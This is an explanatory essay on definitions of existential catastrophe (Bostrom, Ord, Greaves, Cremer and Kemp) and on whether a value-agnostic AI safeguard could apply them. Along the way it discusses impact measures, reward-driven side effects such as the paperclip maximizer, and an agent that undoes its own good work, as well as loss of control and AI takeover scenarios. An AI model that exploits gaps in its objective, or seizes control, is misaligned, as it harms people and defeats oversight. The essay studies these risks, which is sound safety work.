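# Definitions of catastrophe and existential risk, and whether an AI could apply them without knowing human values

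## Why value-agnostic safety needs a definition of catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Philosophers who study such events want a definition so that people can compare dangers and decide how much effort to spend on preventing them. Some AI safety researchers hope to build AI systems that avoid causing catastrophes even if nobody has managed to teach those systems what people value, which requires a test that separates catastrophes from everything else. The best-known definitions make poor tests because they refer to humanity's "potential", "desirable" development or lost value, and an AI would already need to know a good deal about what people value to apply those terms correctly.

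### Side effects and impact measures

The hope comes from research on side effects. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at the AI laboratory DeepMind, explained on the podcast AXRP that a side effect is an impact on the environment that an agent (any system that picks actions in pursuit of a goal) does not need to have to achieve its objective. In her example, an agent such as a robot has to cross a room, and a vase stands in the direct path. If the designers reward the robot only for reaching the far side quickly, it will break the vase, although it could have gone around. The robot does this without malfunctioning, because the designers left the vase out of the objective. They will also leave out nearly everything else they care about, because there is too much to list.

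Krakovna thinks many of the disasters people fear from far more capable systems can also be described as side effects. In a well-known thought experiment, for example, an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible destroys the Earth by converting it into paperclips.

An impact measure is a quantity that stands for how much an agent changes the world. The designer subtracts it from the reward, so that the agent maximises

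U = u − μR

where u is the score for the task, R is the measured impact and μ is a number that sets how heavily impact weighs against the task. With μ at zero the robot breaks the vase. With μ high enough it walks around, and with μ far too high it may never set off. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, split the job of computing R into three parts: choosing a default world to compare with, measuring the distance from it, and predicting what each action will do.

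Krakovna's own proposal, relative reachability, measures distance by lost options:

impact = (1/|S|) × Σ max(reach(b, s) − reach(x, s), 0)

Here S is the set of all possible states of the environment, and the sum runs over every state s in S. The agent's actions have led to state x, and doing nothing would have led to state b. In the simplest version, reach(b, s) is 1 if the agent can get from b to s and 0 if it cannot. For example, a room with a robot and a vase might have four states, with the robot on the left or right and the vase whole or broken. If the robot does nothing, it can still reach all four. If it smashes the vase, it can reach only the two in which the vase is broken, so the impact is 2/4. If it walks around the vase, it can still reach all four, so the impact is zero. A finer version reduces the reach value as the number of steps between the states increases, so breaking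 a vase that the robot could glue back together still counts as a partial loss.

Nobody had to tell this robot that people like vases, and that is the attraction of the approach.

The choice of default world also causes problems. An agent rewarded simply for keeping states reachable has a reason to interfere with other people. In Krakovna's test case, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a person who will eat it. Eating the sushi closes off options, so the agent gains by pushing it off the belt. Comparing with a world in which the agent does nothing removes that incentive, since the person eats the sushi there too. But if the comparison is with a world in which the agent never acted, the agent has a reason to undo its own good work. It might cure cancer and then kill enough people to keep the death rate where it was. If "doing nothing" instead means doing nothing from this moment on, a self-driving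 car on a bend would crash in the default world. These look like engineering problems, and a better default world might fix some of them without any appeal to values, but deciding which changes count is a harder problem.

### Two reasons to leave human values out

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner listed properties that a good impact measure should have. One was that it be value-agnostic, meaning that it works without information about human values. He gave a strategic reason and a practical reason for this requirement.

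The strategic reason to keep human values out of an impact measure is that the measure is a backup for value alignment, the attempt to give an AI the right goals. It is useful to the extent that people suspect alignment will fail. If a designer builds the measure on a learned model of human preferences, the backup depends on the part most likely to fail. Turner added that the measure can be no more accurate than that model.

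His practical reason is that a robust value-sensitive measure would be what he calls "value-alignment complete". If a function reliably scored every change in the world for badness, with good changes scoring negative, an agent whose only goal was to minimise that score would do what people want. Building the function is therefore at least as hard as solving alignment, and anyone who had it would no longer need a backup.

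The practical reason applies only to a measure that scores everything correctly. Flipping the sign of a rough measure that registers a few kinds of harm does not produce an aligned agent, and Turner acknowledged that an approximation might produce reasonable outcomes. The strategic reason also applies to rough measures, so it is harder to avoid. In 2020 Turner stopped endorsing the list as a way of grading impact measures, but neither reason depends on the grading.

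Krakovna told AXRP that an impact measure probably cannot be both value-agnostic and useful, a view she shares with the researcher Rohin Shah. In an example from Stuart Armstrong, an agent knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody would mind if the water were ordinary, but people might mind very much if it were some special kind, and the measure can't distinguish the two spills without information about their preferences. Krakovna would include preferences in how the measure represents the world or in how it weights different options. She suggested, without much confidence, that a separate low-impact term would still be easier to interpret than one large reward function. That may well be true, and it would help people catch mistakes, but the measure would still depend on the same knowledge as the goals it is supposed to guard against.

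### What "value-laden" means

Turner defined the opposite term, "value-laden", by quoting an article from Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment. The article is now on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, under the title *Value-laden*. According to the article, a category is value-laden when it "passes through human goals and desires", so that an agent could not reliably identify it without a lot of complicated information about those goals and desires and how to apply them.

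The entry's main example is an AI that must cure cancer without important side effects. Suppose one cure raises a patient's level of thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5%, which probably matters little. Another raises serotonin by 5% and noticeably changes the patient's emotional state, which matters a lot. An AI could understand the biochemistry of both perfectly and still be unable to tell which change is important, because that depends on what patients care about. The entry ties this to David Hume's distinction between statements about what is and statements about what ought to be. Learning more biology settles only questions about what is.

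Some words look factual but depend on values. Suppose programmers teach an AI the category "person" by labeling Alice, Bob and Carol as people, and rocks and shoes as not people. The AI then encounters a brain that was cryonically frozen in the hope of later revival. By most physical measures, the brain resembles a rock more than it does Alice. People who want to protect thinking beings would presume it is a person until shown otherwise, but their reasons played no part in distinguishing Alice from the shoes.

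A language model that has learned from a large share of human writing has plenty of this information, and it can explain why the serotonin matters. So machines can apply at least some value-laden words. Turner's strategic reason still holds, because he worried that an AI's understanding of human values might be wrong in some important way, or might not govern what it does.

Arbital proposes getting around this by penalising every impact, which would cover the important ones along with the trivial. A broad category can be simpler to specify than a narrow one inside it, much as "every possible book" takes fewer words to describe than the contents of one particular book. But people want some impacts. Arbital's *Low impact* considers an AI with the task of painting all cars pink. Owners will notice the new colour, and nobody would want the AI to prevent that. If the paint contains tiny machines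 that keep copying themselves, the copying is also a consequence of the task. To allow the noticing and forbid the copying, the designer needs a line between acceptable and bad consequences, and drawing it requires value judgements. The entry considers a value-neutral substitute, which is to allow only the consequences typical of the task. Nearly every way of painting a car gets noticed, while very few end in runaway machines. However, the entry also notes that an AI shutting down a nuclear plant should work to prevent a radiation leak, rather than aim for whatever amount of consequence is typical of shutdowns.

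### Blocking only catastrophes

Krakovna describes research on side effects as "minimalistic value alignment". In her view, human values are complicated, but a general heuristic about what people do not want may be easier to capture, and an AI that follows it could at least avoid turning everything into paperclips. Preventing only catastrophes is a more minimal goal still, because a test for catastrophe can ignore cases like the vase and the pink cars, which a general measure of side effects has to judge correctly.

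There are decent reasons to think this is easier. A broken vase and the end of civilisation differ so much in size that a line drawn almost anywhere between them would classify nearly all everyday actions correctly. People also agree far more about extreme outcomes than about moderate ones. Someone who does not care about most of what their neighbours care about will usually still want to be alive and free to act.

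Physical size, however, can be a poor guide to whether an event is a catastrophe. Naiff and Goel retell an argument in which an AI calculates that its actions have very slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing every human being is trivial by comparison if the measure is displaced mass. A purely physical measure can therefore rank events in the wrong order where the order matters most. Similarly, any action will eventually rearrange the atmosphere, so a count of moved air molecules cannot distinguish the flap of a butterfly's wing from a deliberate hurricane. Counting deaths or economic losses would deal with both of these cases, but it would miss others. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* points out that a totalitarian regime could come to power with little or no bloodshed or economic damage.

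So the modest aim still needs a definition, and the definition depends on which disasters it should cover. A global catastrophe is a worldwide disaster from which humanity may recover. A pandemic that killed a billion people and left the rest to rebuild would be one, without being existential. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 contains a version of this distinction. As quoted in The Honest Broker's *Global Existential Risks* (2024), it defines an "existential risk" as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, and a "global catastrophic risk" as one concerning events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization". Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in the RAND report that followed from the Act. Philosophers usually mean more than extinction by "existential". Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition, quoted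 in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, also covers outcomes that "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. A dictatorship that never ended could qualify even with everyone still alive.

The two concepts are hard for an AI to apply in different ways. Identifying a global catastrophe requires a threshold of harm, while identifying an existential catastrophe other than extinction requires a forecast that the damage will last.

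### Descriptive and evaluative definitions

People discuss existential catastrophes because they would be so bad, but Greaves (2023) observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the definition need not contain evaluative ideas for that reason. She calls a definition "purely descriptive" if it uses no evaluative concepts. A definition in terms of extinction can be purely descriptive, unlike one in terms of lost value. Whether a definition in terms of lost potential can be depends on what "potential" means, and Greaves finds the more plausible readings at least partly evaluative.

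One can make an evaluative definition more descriptive by replacing its value words with factual ones that seem to pick out the same important cases. Greaves notes that whoever does this relies on their own beliefs about what is good and what is likely to happen, and that the result is often narrower than the original. In her deliberately unrealistic example, a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, who all live in unrelieved torture. The sadist dies, the victims leave no descendants, and life returns to normal after 2200. If there are enough victims, the loss in value could equal that of human extinction, but a definition that requires a catastrophe to depress welfare permanently would exclude the case. Greaves thinks the narrowing can help people concentrate on the dangers they actually face. It is riskier in a safeguard on a capable AI, because the designers would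 have to be right about which cases they can safely leave out.

A descriptive definition also doesn't guarantee a value-agnostic test. "The death of every person" contains no words of praise or blame, but someone applying it may need to know what people care about and why, as the frozen brain example shows.

### Where values can enter

Values may enter a definition at three points: in the reason for caring, in drawing the line, and in applying the line to a case. For example, legislators limit speed because they care that crashes kill people. Values enter again when they choose a limit, say 65 miles per hour, because they are trading safety against travel time. A police officer then points a radar gun at a car and reads 71. That reading doesn't depend on anyone's view about safety or travel time, and it would be the same if the legislators had chosen a foolish limit.

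Lawyers call a law such as a 65-mile-per-hour speed limit a rule. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) uses this example and describes a rule as a determinate legal result that follows from triggering facts. The alternative is a standard, such as an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content in advance, while a standard gets its content only after people have acted. Whoever applies the standard must then weigh safety against travel time to decide what was "reasonable", so value judgments are needed to apply the law as well as to write it.

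Rules prohibit some harmless acts and permit some harmful ones, which Kaplow discusses as over- and underinclusiveness. The 65-mile-per-hour limit prohibits driving 70 on an empty road in clear daylight but allows driving 60 in thick fog. Societies tolerate both errors on the roads. The misses are more serious with a powerful AI, because an AI that searches for the highest-scoring plan a rule permits will tend to find the bad plans that the rule fails to cover. Arbital calls this the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. False alarms matter too, because an AI that treats too many harmless events as catastrophes cannot do much useful work.

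People can use their values to define catastrophe without undermining value-agnostic safety. They can decide beforehand that extinction is worth preventing and how large a disaster must be to count, and write the decision down. The open question for any definition is whether an AI could then apply it as a radar gun applies a speed limit, or would have to judge again what people care about in each new case. If it would, the safeguard relies on the same knowledge of human values that Turner wanted it to do without.

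## Bostrom's definition and the word "desirable"

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as the risk of an outcome that would either wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) limited the first part to premature extinction and changed the second to "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development".

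Bostrom's 2002 definition already depended on a value judgement, before the word "desirable" put one in the main clause. In 2002 he sorted existential disasters into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. A bang is sudden extinction. In a crunch, human life goes on but never develops into "posthumanity", his word for a society of technologically enhanced beings. In a shriek, posthumanity arrives but amounts to a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In a whimper, it arrives and then gradually loses the things people value. Bostrom admitted that nobody can tell which scenarios are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. For example, if a desirable future must contain as many as possible of the people alive now, then even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years from now would be a shriek, because nearly all of them would have died first. He left open whether a desirable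 future must meet that condition.

Bostrom's treatment of extinction changed in the opposite direction. In 2002 he said that the definition of bangs assumes it is not worse to be alive. If it were better not to exist, humanity's collective suicide would not count as a disaster. By 2013 he counted every premature extinction, including any that some theories of value would regard as fairly benign. The later definition is therefore openly evaluative in its main wording but less so in its extinction clause, which someone can apply without deciding whether life is worth living.

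### The four classes

The 2013 classification uses two terms in a special sense. "Humanity" means all intelligent life that originates on Earth, whatever its species. "Technological maturity" means having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible level. Bostrom then distinguishes:

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity.
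- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity. Civilisation might collapse for good, level off far below the maximum, or go on collapsing and rebuilding.
- Flawed realization: humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". "Dismally" means that only a small part of the possible value can be realised, and "irremediably" means that nobody can feasibly put it right later.
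- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and then loses them permanently, perhaps to hostile aliens. The eventual heat death of the universe does not count, provided that humanity has by then realised a reasonably large part of its potential.

Bostrom argues that extinction and stagnation can be specified by "purely descriptive criteria", while flawed realization and subsequent ruination are normative, which makes existential risk partly an evaluative concept. He compares it to "democracy", since we can tell without making a moral judgement that a jar of pebbles is not a democracy, but we cannot classify other cases without one. Some flawed realizations are also easy to recognise. He expects general agreement, for example, that a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem while powerful technology stands unused would be one.

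If the verdict is right, a designer could give an AI the clauses on extinction and stagnation as a test that doesn't require knowing human values, though it would miss the other disasters. Both clauses depend on the idea of technological maturity, since "premature" means "before maturity", so the test is purely descriptive only if that idea is.

### Technological maturity and a plateau that people choose

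Technological maturity seems to be a descriptive notion. Judging whether a civilisation has it would take a great deal of physics and engineering, but no opinion about whether colonising space is a good idea. Bostrom requires only that the civilisation could develop and deploy the technologies quickly if it decided to. "Economic productivity" is a possible exception, because economists value output by what people will pay for it, but this probably makes little difference near the limits of what physics allows.

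Bostrom chose the idea because a mature civilisation could produce outcomes that would plausibly be of great value, such as astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives. It would use matter and energy far more efficiently than people do now, and by settling space it would also have far more of both. Value judgements therefore determine both why the risk matters and where the definition draws the line. The difficulty is that many people would draw the line somewhere else. Depending on values is not an objection by itself, since a speed limit depends on them in the same two ways.

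Under Bostrom's definition, humanity has permanently stagnated if it survives but never reaches technological maturity, whether or not anyone forced it to stop. This would include a case where people decide that they have enough technology and stop before reaching maturity. The plateaus that Bostrom describes, however, mostly involve coercion. In 2013 he mentioned a stable global regime that blocks technological change and might use surveillance and neurochemical manipulation to stay in power. In 2002 his examples were a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that comes to dominate the world, and Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*.

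Cremer and Kemp (2024) point out in *Democratising Risk* that this definition counts extinction in a nuclear war as an existential catastrophe, but also a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. They suspect that few people would regard these as equally bad. Bostrom does say that the other classes are of "comparable seriousness" to extinction.

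Bostrom's main definition gives a less clear answer about the chosen plateau. If each generation decides to stay where it is, and could decide otherwise, nobody has destroyed any potential. But elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom describes the catastrophe as a permanent and drastic failure to realise potential, and a plateau that lasted until humanity's end would be such a failure. Choosing between the two readings requires a value judgement about whether a society may reasonably decline to realise its potential.

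An AI could avoid the question by taking the stagnation clause literally. It would then not need to know what people want, though it would need a very long forecast to know that humanity will "never" reach maturity. But this reading would produce a serious false alarm, because the AI would have to refuse to help with a permanent halt to technological development that everybody had freely agreed on, just as it would refuse to help start a nuclear war.

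Bostrom explains his distrust of plateaus by comparing present-day humanity to a rocket in mid-air. Its crew could keep it in one place for longer by burning just enough fuel to hover, but it would crash when the fuel ran out. The better policy is to burn fuel faster and reach space, where the rocket can travel for a very long time. This is a decent argument that a technological plateau would be dangerous, but it does not show that a plateau would be a catastrophe if it lasted a billion years and went well, which is the case Cremer and Kemp describe.

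### A rich future without consciousness

The stagnation clause covers a case that many people would leave out, and the two descriptive clauses miss disasters that nearly everyone would include. In one of Bostrom's examples of flawed realization, machine intelligence replaces biological intelligence and its civilisation is very wealthy and capable, but the machines have no conscious experience.

This future does not count as extinction, because Bostrom takes "intelligent" to mean capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture, and the machines can do all of that. It isn't stagnation either, because their technology is mature. A test built only from the descriptive clauses would not classify this future as an existential catastrophe, even if the machines had killed every human being to bring it about.

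Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, found a similar gap in the 2002 wording. Suppose somebody uploads the mind of a religious extremist to a computer. The mind copies itself, and the copies work out how to make themselves superintelligent. They destroy humanity, then colonise space and live happily from then on. Intelligent life from Earth has survived, and on a transhumanist view of progress it has fulfilled its potential, so under the 2002 wording this is not an existential catastrophe. Torres points out that Bostrom certainly regards such an event as one. Torres tentatively suggests defining the victims as the present population or any future population "that we care about". This would give the right answer, but an AI would have to know whom people care about to apply it.

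Bostrom can classify the unconscious machines as a catastrophe only by adding the value judgement that wealth is worth little if nobody experiences anything. An AI would also have to find out whether the machines are conscious, which is a very hard factual question. If they are not, that alone would not prove a catastrophe. Greaves notes that a takeover by non-sentient AI need not be an existential catastrophe if that AI goes on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives.

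Adding a rule about consciousness would leave many related cases unsettled. Bostrom lists a future with far less consciousness than its resources allow, one whose minds are much less happy than they could have been, and one full of very happy minds that lacks "some other crucial ingredient". He also suggests that a mature civilisation might count as flawed if it never helped suffering wild animals. Someone who thinks people should leave nature alone would disagree, even if the two agreed about every fact.

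"Dismally" needs a threshold as well. The exact threshold would hardly matter if nearly all futures were either very good or very bad, because even a rough idea of value would then sort most of them correctly. Bostrom has written that the concept of existential risk is most useful in that situation, and less useful if plausible futures vary continuously in value. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) contains several arguments that they may well vary continuously. In one, a person becomes permanent dictator of the world, and the resulting society could be anything from terrible to ideal, depending mostly on what the dictator wants.

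The same essay describes losses that any definition limited to drastic losses would exclude. Suppose a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but would make civilisation 5% less valuable at all later times. If a future with neither extinction nor the government is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Bostrom's rule of thumb for altruists, "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Anyone who followed it strictly would choose the government and accept the larger expected loss, since a 5% reduction is not drastic.

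### Catastrophes that people want, and catastrophes that are not bad

Even an AI that knew exactly what everyone wanted could not apply Bostrom's definition reliably. He imagines a completely trustworthy genie who offers to grant humanity any wish for its future. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, Bostrom thinks a serious existential risk would remain, because people might choose a future that seems the most desirable but turns out to be dismally flawed.

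"Desirable" in his definition therefore cannot mean "desired", so applying the definition requires knowing what people ought to want. An AI can learn a lot about what people want from what they say and do, but the genie's customers are wrong about what they ought to want, and their words and behaviour would reflect the same mistake.

Bostrom advises people in this position to take moral doubt seriously. Suppose an event would reduce biodiversity and have no other effect on any being that matters morally. We may not know whether biodiversity is valuable for its own sake, but if we are sure that losing it would not be good and unsure whether it would be bad, we have a reason to prevent the loss. He extends this to existential risk, which for him includes situations where people know what will happen and reasonably judge that it might be existentially bad, even if it is not in fact bad. This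 seems prudent for people setting priorities, but in a safeguard it would produce many false alarms, because almost any large and lasting change would be terrible according to some reasonable person's moral view.

Bostrom also says that it is "on no account a conceptual truth" that existential catastrophes are bad. One could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain to happen. This is consistent with his defining a flawed realization by its lost value, because that loss is relative to what humanity could have achieved, whereas the overall badness of an event depends on what would have happened without it. If a war were certain to kill everyone unless a global regime took power and froze technology forever, the takeover would be an existential catastrophe but still better than the war.

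An AI with an absolute rule against causing existential catastrophes would refuse to help install the regime. A safety designer might accept that, since an AI allowed to cause one catastrophe to prevent another could do enormous damage if its forecast were wrong. The designer has to decide in advance whether the rule allows exceptions. If it does, the AI will have to compare how bad the two catastrophes are.

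### Keeping options open

Bostrom offers a second way of looking at existential risk, which starts from the idea that we may be confused about what is valuable and may not even be able to imagine the best futures. If so, it is very important to preserve, and ideally improve, our ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. He would like humanity to reach a state in which it has far more intelligence, technology and resources, sounder judgement, and a much greater ability to solve global coordination problems. He adds that getting there should not corrupt people's values.

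This makes the definition much less dependent on values. People can judge that an event would be a disaster without describing the best future or settling the dispute about wild animals. Coordination and technology expand what humanity could do, and an AI could assess both with fairly little knowledge of ethics. Proposals to measure how much power humans keep rely on a similar hope.

But Bostrom wants a future humanity with "great powers and a propensity to use them wisely", and the genie shows why he needs the second part. People with every option available might still choose a dismal one and be unable to undo it. "Wisely", "sounder" and "corrupted" are value-laden words. Suppose people spend thirty years discussing ethics with an AI adviser and end up caring much less about privacy than their parents did. The adviser may have helped them think more clearly, or it may have manipulated them.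 They have as many options as before, so counting options won't show which happened, and someone has to judge whether their values improved.

Bostrom also does not want to keep every option open. He warns of a possible discovery that would let many individuals cause immense destruction with no possible defence, and he thinks civilisation could not survive if everyone had access to it. Keeping humanity's options open therefore requires taking some options away from individuals. However, he thinks humanity should ideally gain the means to end its own existence, in case long and careful deliberation shows that this would be best. He adds that these means might benefit only people wise enough not to use them by mistake.

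Cremer and Kemp object to the philosopher Toby Ord's use of option value in his work, which also defines existential risk in terms of humanity's potential. They argue that the options worth keeping are presumably the morally valuable ones, and that people must already have a view of what is valuable to recognise a dystopia. The objection also applies to Bostrom. His proposal lets people postpone many questions about the best future, but an AI would need some answers about wisdom and corruption from the start.

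### Whose values the definition depends on

Cremer and Kemp object more broadly that defining existential risk by lost value ties the whole field to the ethics of one group. They call the group's outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and identify three parts. Transhumanists see value in exploring enhanced, posthuman ways of living. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of well-being, counting everyone who will ever exist. Strong longtermists hold that the effects of some choices on the far future matter most. Someone who accepts all three will regard a permanent technological plateau as a huge loss, but people who accept none may not mind it.

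Some evidence suggests that few people share this outlook. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broad family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They also cite a 2007 survey of an international transhumanist association. Of its 760 respondents, 90% were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. This survey shows that committed transhumanists were an unusual group, but not how many other people would accept some of their conclusions, which Cremer and Kemp say nobody knows.

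People disagree about what humanity's "potential" is. Torres mentions anarcho-primitivists, who might hold that life will reach its full potential when humanity returns to hunting and gathering, and thinks no facts could settle the dispute. But even if one side is right, an AI could not discover which by measuring productivity.

Cremer and Kemp do credit Bostrom with transparency. He says that he means technological maturity, so readers can see what they are rejecting, which is harder when an author leaves "potential" or "value" undefined. Cremer and Kemp propose separating the study of how extinctions and global catastrophes happen from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. A designer of value-agnostic safeguards could then use the scientific half without a theory of the good, but permanent tyranny would fall in the ethical half. They suggest beginning the ethical work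 with dystopias that most theories of value would reject, and they expect risk analysis to remain partly value-laden even with this separation.

Bostrom had already argued in 2013 that concern about existential catastrophe does not depend on utilitarianism. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees humanity's future as a vast shared project that includes the search for knowledge, the hope for a more just and peaceful society, and people's interest in their grandchildren's lives. A catastrophe would end or drastically limit this project. It would also frustrate many strong preferences, which matters to anyone who thinks that satisfying preferences is good. Some people feel a duty to pass on what their ancestors left them. Religious believers may think that God would be displeased if people destroyed His creation. And if a small genocide is wrong and a large one is no less wrong, then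 killing everyone is presumably wrong too. Bostrom grants that these views may differ on how bad a catastrophe would be and how much priority to give to preventing it.

The argument is convincing about extinction and fairly convincing about the violent collapse of civilisation. It gives much less support to the idea that failing to reach technological maturity is a catastrophe. People who had chosen Cremer and Kemp's billion-year plateau would have what they wanted, and would still hand down their inheritance to their children. Adams might regret the end of some scientific research, but most of the project he describes could continue. Cremer and Kemp likewise find a strong case for concern about extinction under different theories of value, and expect far more disagreement about which futures are worth protecting.

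## Ord and Greaves on lost potential and lost expected value

Bostrom's definition has two parts, premature extinction and the destruction of the potential for "desirable" development. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) shortened this by defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's longterm potential. Extinction needs no separate mention because, as Greaves explains, an extinct humanity has no potential left. Ord also dropped the word "desirable", but anyone who applies his definition still has to judge which kinds of development are desirable.

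Ord describes lost potential as a trap in which humanity can reach only a bad set of futures. The trap could be a world without humans, one where civilisation has collapsed and cannot recover, or a dystopia in which civilisation is intact but has "little or no value". As with Bostrom's flawed realization, recognising the dystopia requires a value judgement.

"Humanity" is also broad here. *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes Ord as extending it to any new kinds of moral agents that humans create, and explains "potential" as the potential to bring about or protect whatever turns out to be of value. Someone applying the definition to a world run by machines would therefore have to decide whether the machines are moral agents and whether they are protecting anything valuable.

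Ord also counts some futures in which nothing gets worse as existential catastrophes. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes a passage in which he writes that if humanity could do far better than it does today, anything that permanently locks in the present state is an existential catastrophe. His example is an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress. He compares it to parents choosing not to educate their child, who doesn't suffer straight away but may have lost most of what life could have offered. The comparison is weaker for a society that has thought hard about its choice, because the child had no say, though the later generations who must live with the choice would have no say either.

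People who work on AI policy use Ord's definition to identify the worst cases. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) treats it as a natural boundary between "strict" loss of control over AI, from which society could never recover, and less absolute forms. Its example of an existential catastrophe is a nuclear winter that leads to a prolonged collapse of agriculture. This example shows how much the boundary depends on forecasting, because a prolonged collapse destroys humanity's potential only if the survivors would never rebuild.

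### A regime with a small chance of escape

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, had already found a case that a definition based on potential handles badly. A totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth, and humanity has only a slight chance of ever escaping. This seems to count as an existential catastrophe, because people should try to prevent it for the same reasons as other existential catastrophes. But if humanity does escape and recover, it is odd to say that the takeover permanently destroyed its potential.

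Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that potential comes in degrees, and proposed that an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Expected value is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. Under this definition, the takeover is a catastrophe when it happens, whatever happens later, because it makes good futures much less likely. If humanity does get out, that is a second event with the opposite effect, which they call an "existential eucatastrophe", borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. The origin of life on Earth may have been another.

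The new definition gives a clear answer about the regime, but it uses the word "value" in its main clause. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that "value" simply means whatever we care about and want in the world, and that it plays the same role as "desirable" in Bostrom's definition. Cremer and Kemp likewise describe the expected-value definitions as more abstract than Bostrom's but very similar.

### Three ways to read "potential"

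In his book, Ord deliberately left open how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential. He mentioned two options in a note: the value of the best future still available to us, and the expected value of the future if we followed the best possible policy. Greaves examines both, along with plain expected value, and accepts only the last.

Suppose potential is the value of the best future that remains possible. Greaves first doubts that this quantity ever falls. Somebody who skips a party where they would have met their soulmate might still meet the same person some other way. Even after human extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore everyone exactly as they were. One could reply that only realistic possibilities count, but then the probability of each future matters, which leads back to expected value.

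Her other objection uses a modified version of an example from Cotton-Barratt and Ord, and she calls her version "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". A totalitarian regime takes over the world, and its structure and technology make it very likely to last until humans die out. There is about a 1% chance that somebody will overthrow it. The best possible future is still available, so on this reading humanity has lost no potential. Greaves thinks the small chance of escape is welcome but plainly not enough to stop the takeover from being an existential catastrophe.

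A safeguard built on this reading would be close to useless, because an AI could imprison everyone on Earth and pass the test by leaving a door that somebody might conceivably find. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, adds that the prisoners' chances hardly matter to this test. In a footnote to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he points out that very good futures remain "open" to a totalitarian government or an AI in charge of the world, which could choose them if it wanted, in the same sense that it is open to him to jump out of a window.

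The other option in Ord's note was to calculate expected value assuming that humanity acts as well as it can. Greaves rejects this because, in many of the scenarios people worry about, the catastrophe results from humanity not acting well. A dictatorship, for example, would end immediately if everyone, including the dictator, did the best possible thing. The assumption therefore excludes cases that the definition should cover.

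One attraction of the lost-potential definition is that it separates having good options from using them. Suppose a new movement persuades most people, by fair argument, to adopt a way of life that an evaluator thinks is nearly worthless. People could change their minds at any time, but they probably won't. Plain expected value falls as far as it would if a tyrant had forced the same way of life on them. Someone who values free choice for its own sake could include it in the value function, but the expected-value definition doesn't include it by default.

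Greaves concludes that "potential", properly understood, is theoretically equivalent to expected value, and that speaking of expected value directly is less confusing. Carlsmith takes a similar view but doesn't settle on a formula. He counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it drastically reduces the value of the trajectories along which civilisation could "realistically" develop, and whether a trajectory is realistic depends partly on its probability.

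### Greaves's formula

Greaves makes "a large fraction" precise by comparing the loss with the loss from human extinction. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V | C] > α × (E[V] − E[V | X])

Here V is the value of the future, and E[V] is its expected value as things stand. E[V | C] is its expected value given that C happens, and X is the event that humanity goes extinct immediately but painlessly. The left side is the loss in expected value from C, and the bracket on the right is the loss from extinction. The fraction α sets how large the first loss must be relative to the second. Greaves says one might choose 90%, though 50% would also be reasonable. She thinks a somewhat arbitrary number is appropriate because the concept is similarly vague.

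To illustrate the formula, suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 100 or 40, so its expected value is 70. Extinction is worth 0, which makes the benchmark 70. Then a regime like the one in the escape-hatch case takes over. There is a 99% chance that it lasts, in which case the future is worth 5, and a 1% chance that people overthrow it and reach the future worth 100. The expected value is now 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100 = 5.95. The takeover has reduced the expected value by 64.05, or 91.5% of the benchmark. It is therefore an existential catastrophe even if α is 0.9, although the best possible future is still worth 100.

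Only the differences between these numbers matter. Adding 1,000 to the value of every future, including extinction, would leave the loss at 91.5%. An evaluator therefore needs to know how much better one future is than another, but not where the true zero of value lies.

Suppose that a second evaluator agrees with every probability but thinks that life under the regime would be worth 30. Perhaps the regime keeps people healthy and entertained, and this evaluator cares less about political freedom. The expected value after the takeover is then 30.7 and the loss is 56% of the benchmark, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe at α = 0.5 but not at α = 0.9. The two evaluators differ about what a life without freedom is worth, so more observation of the regime would not settle their disagreement. An AI using the formula would need a value for such a life before it could classify the takeover.

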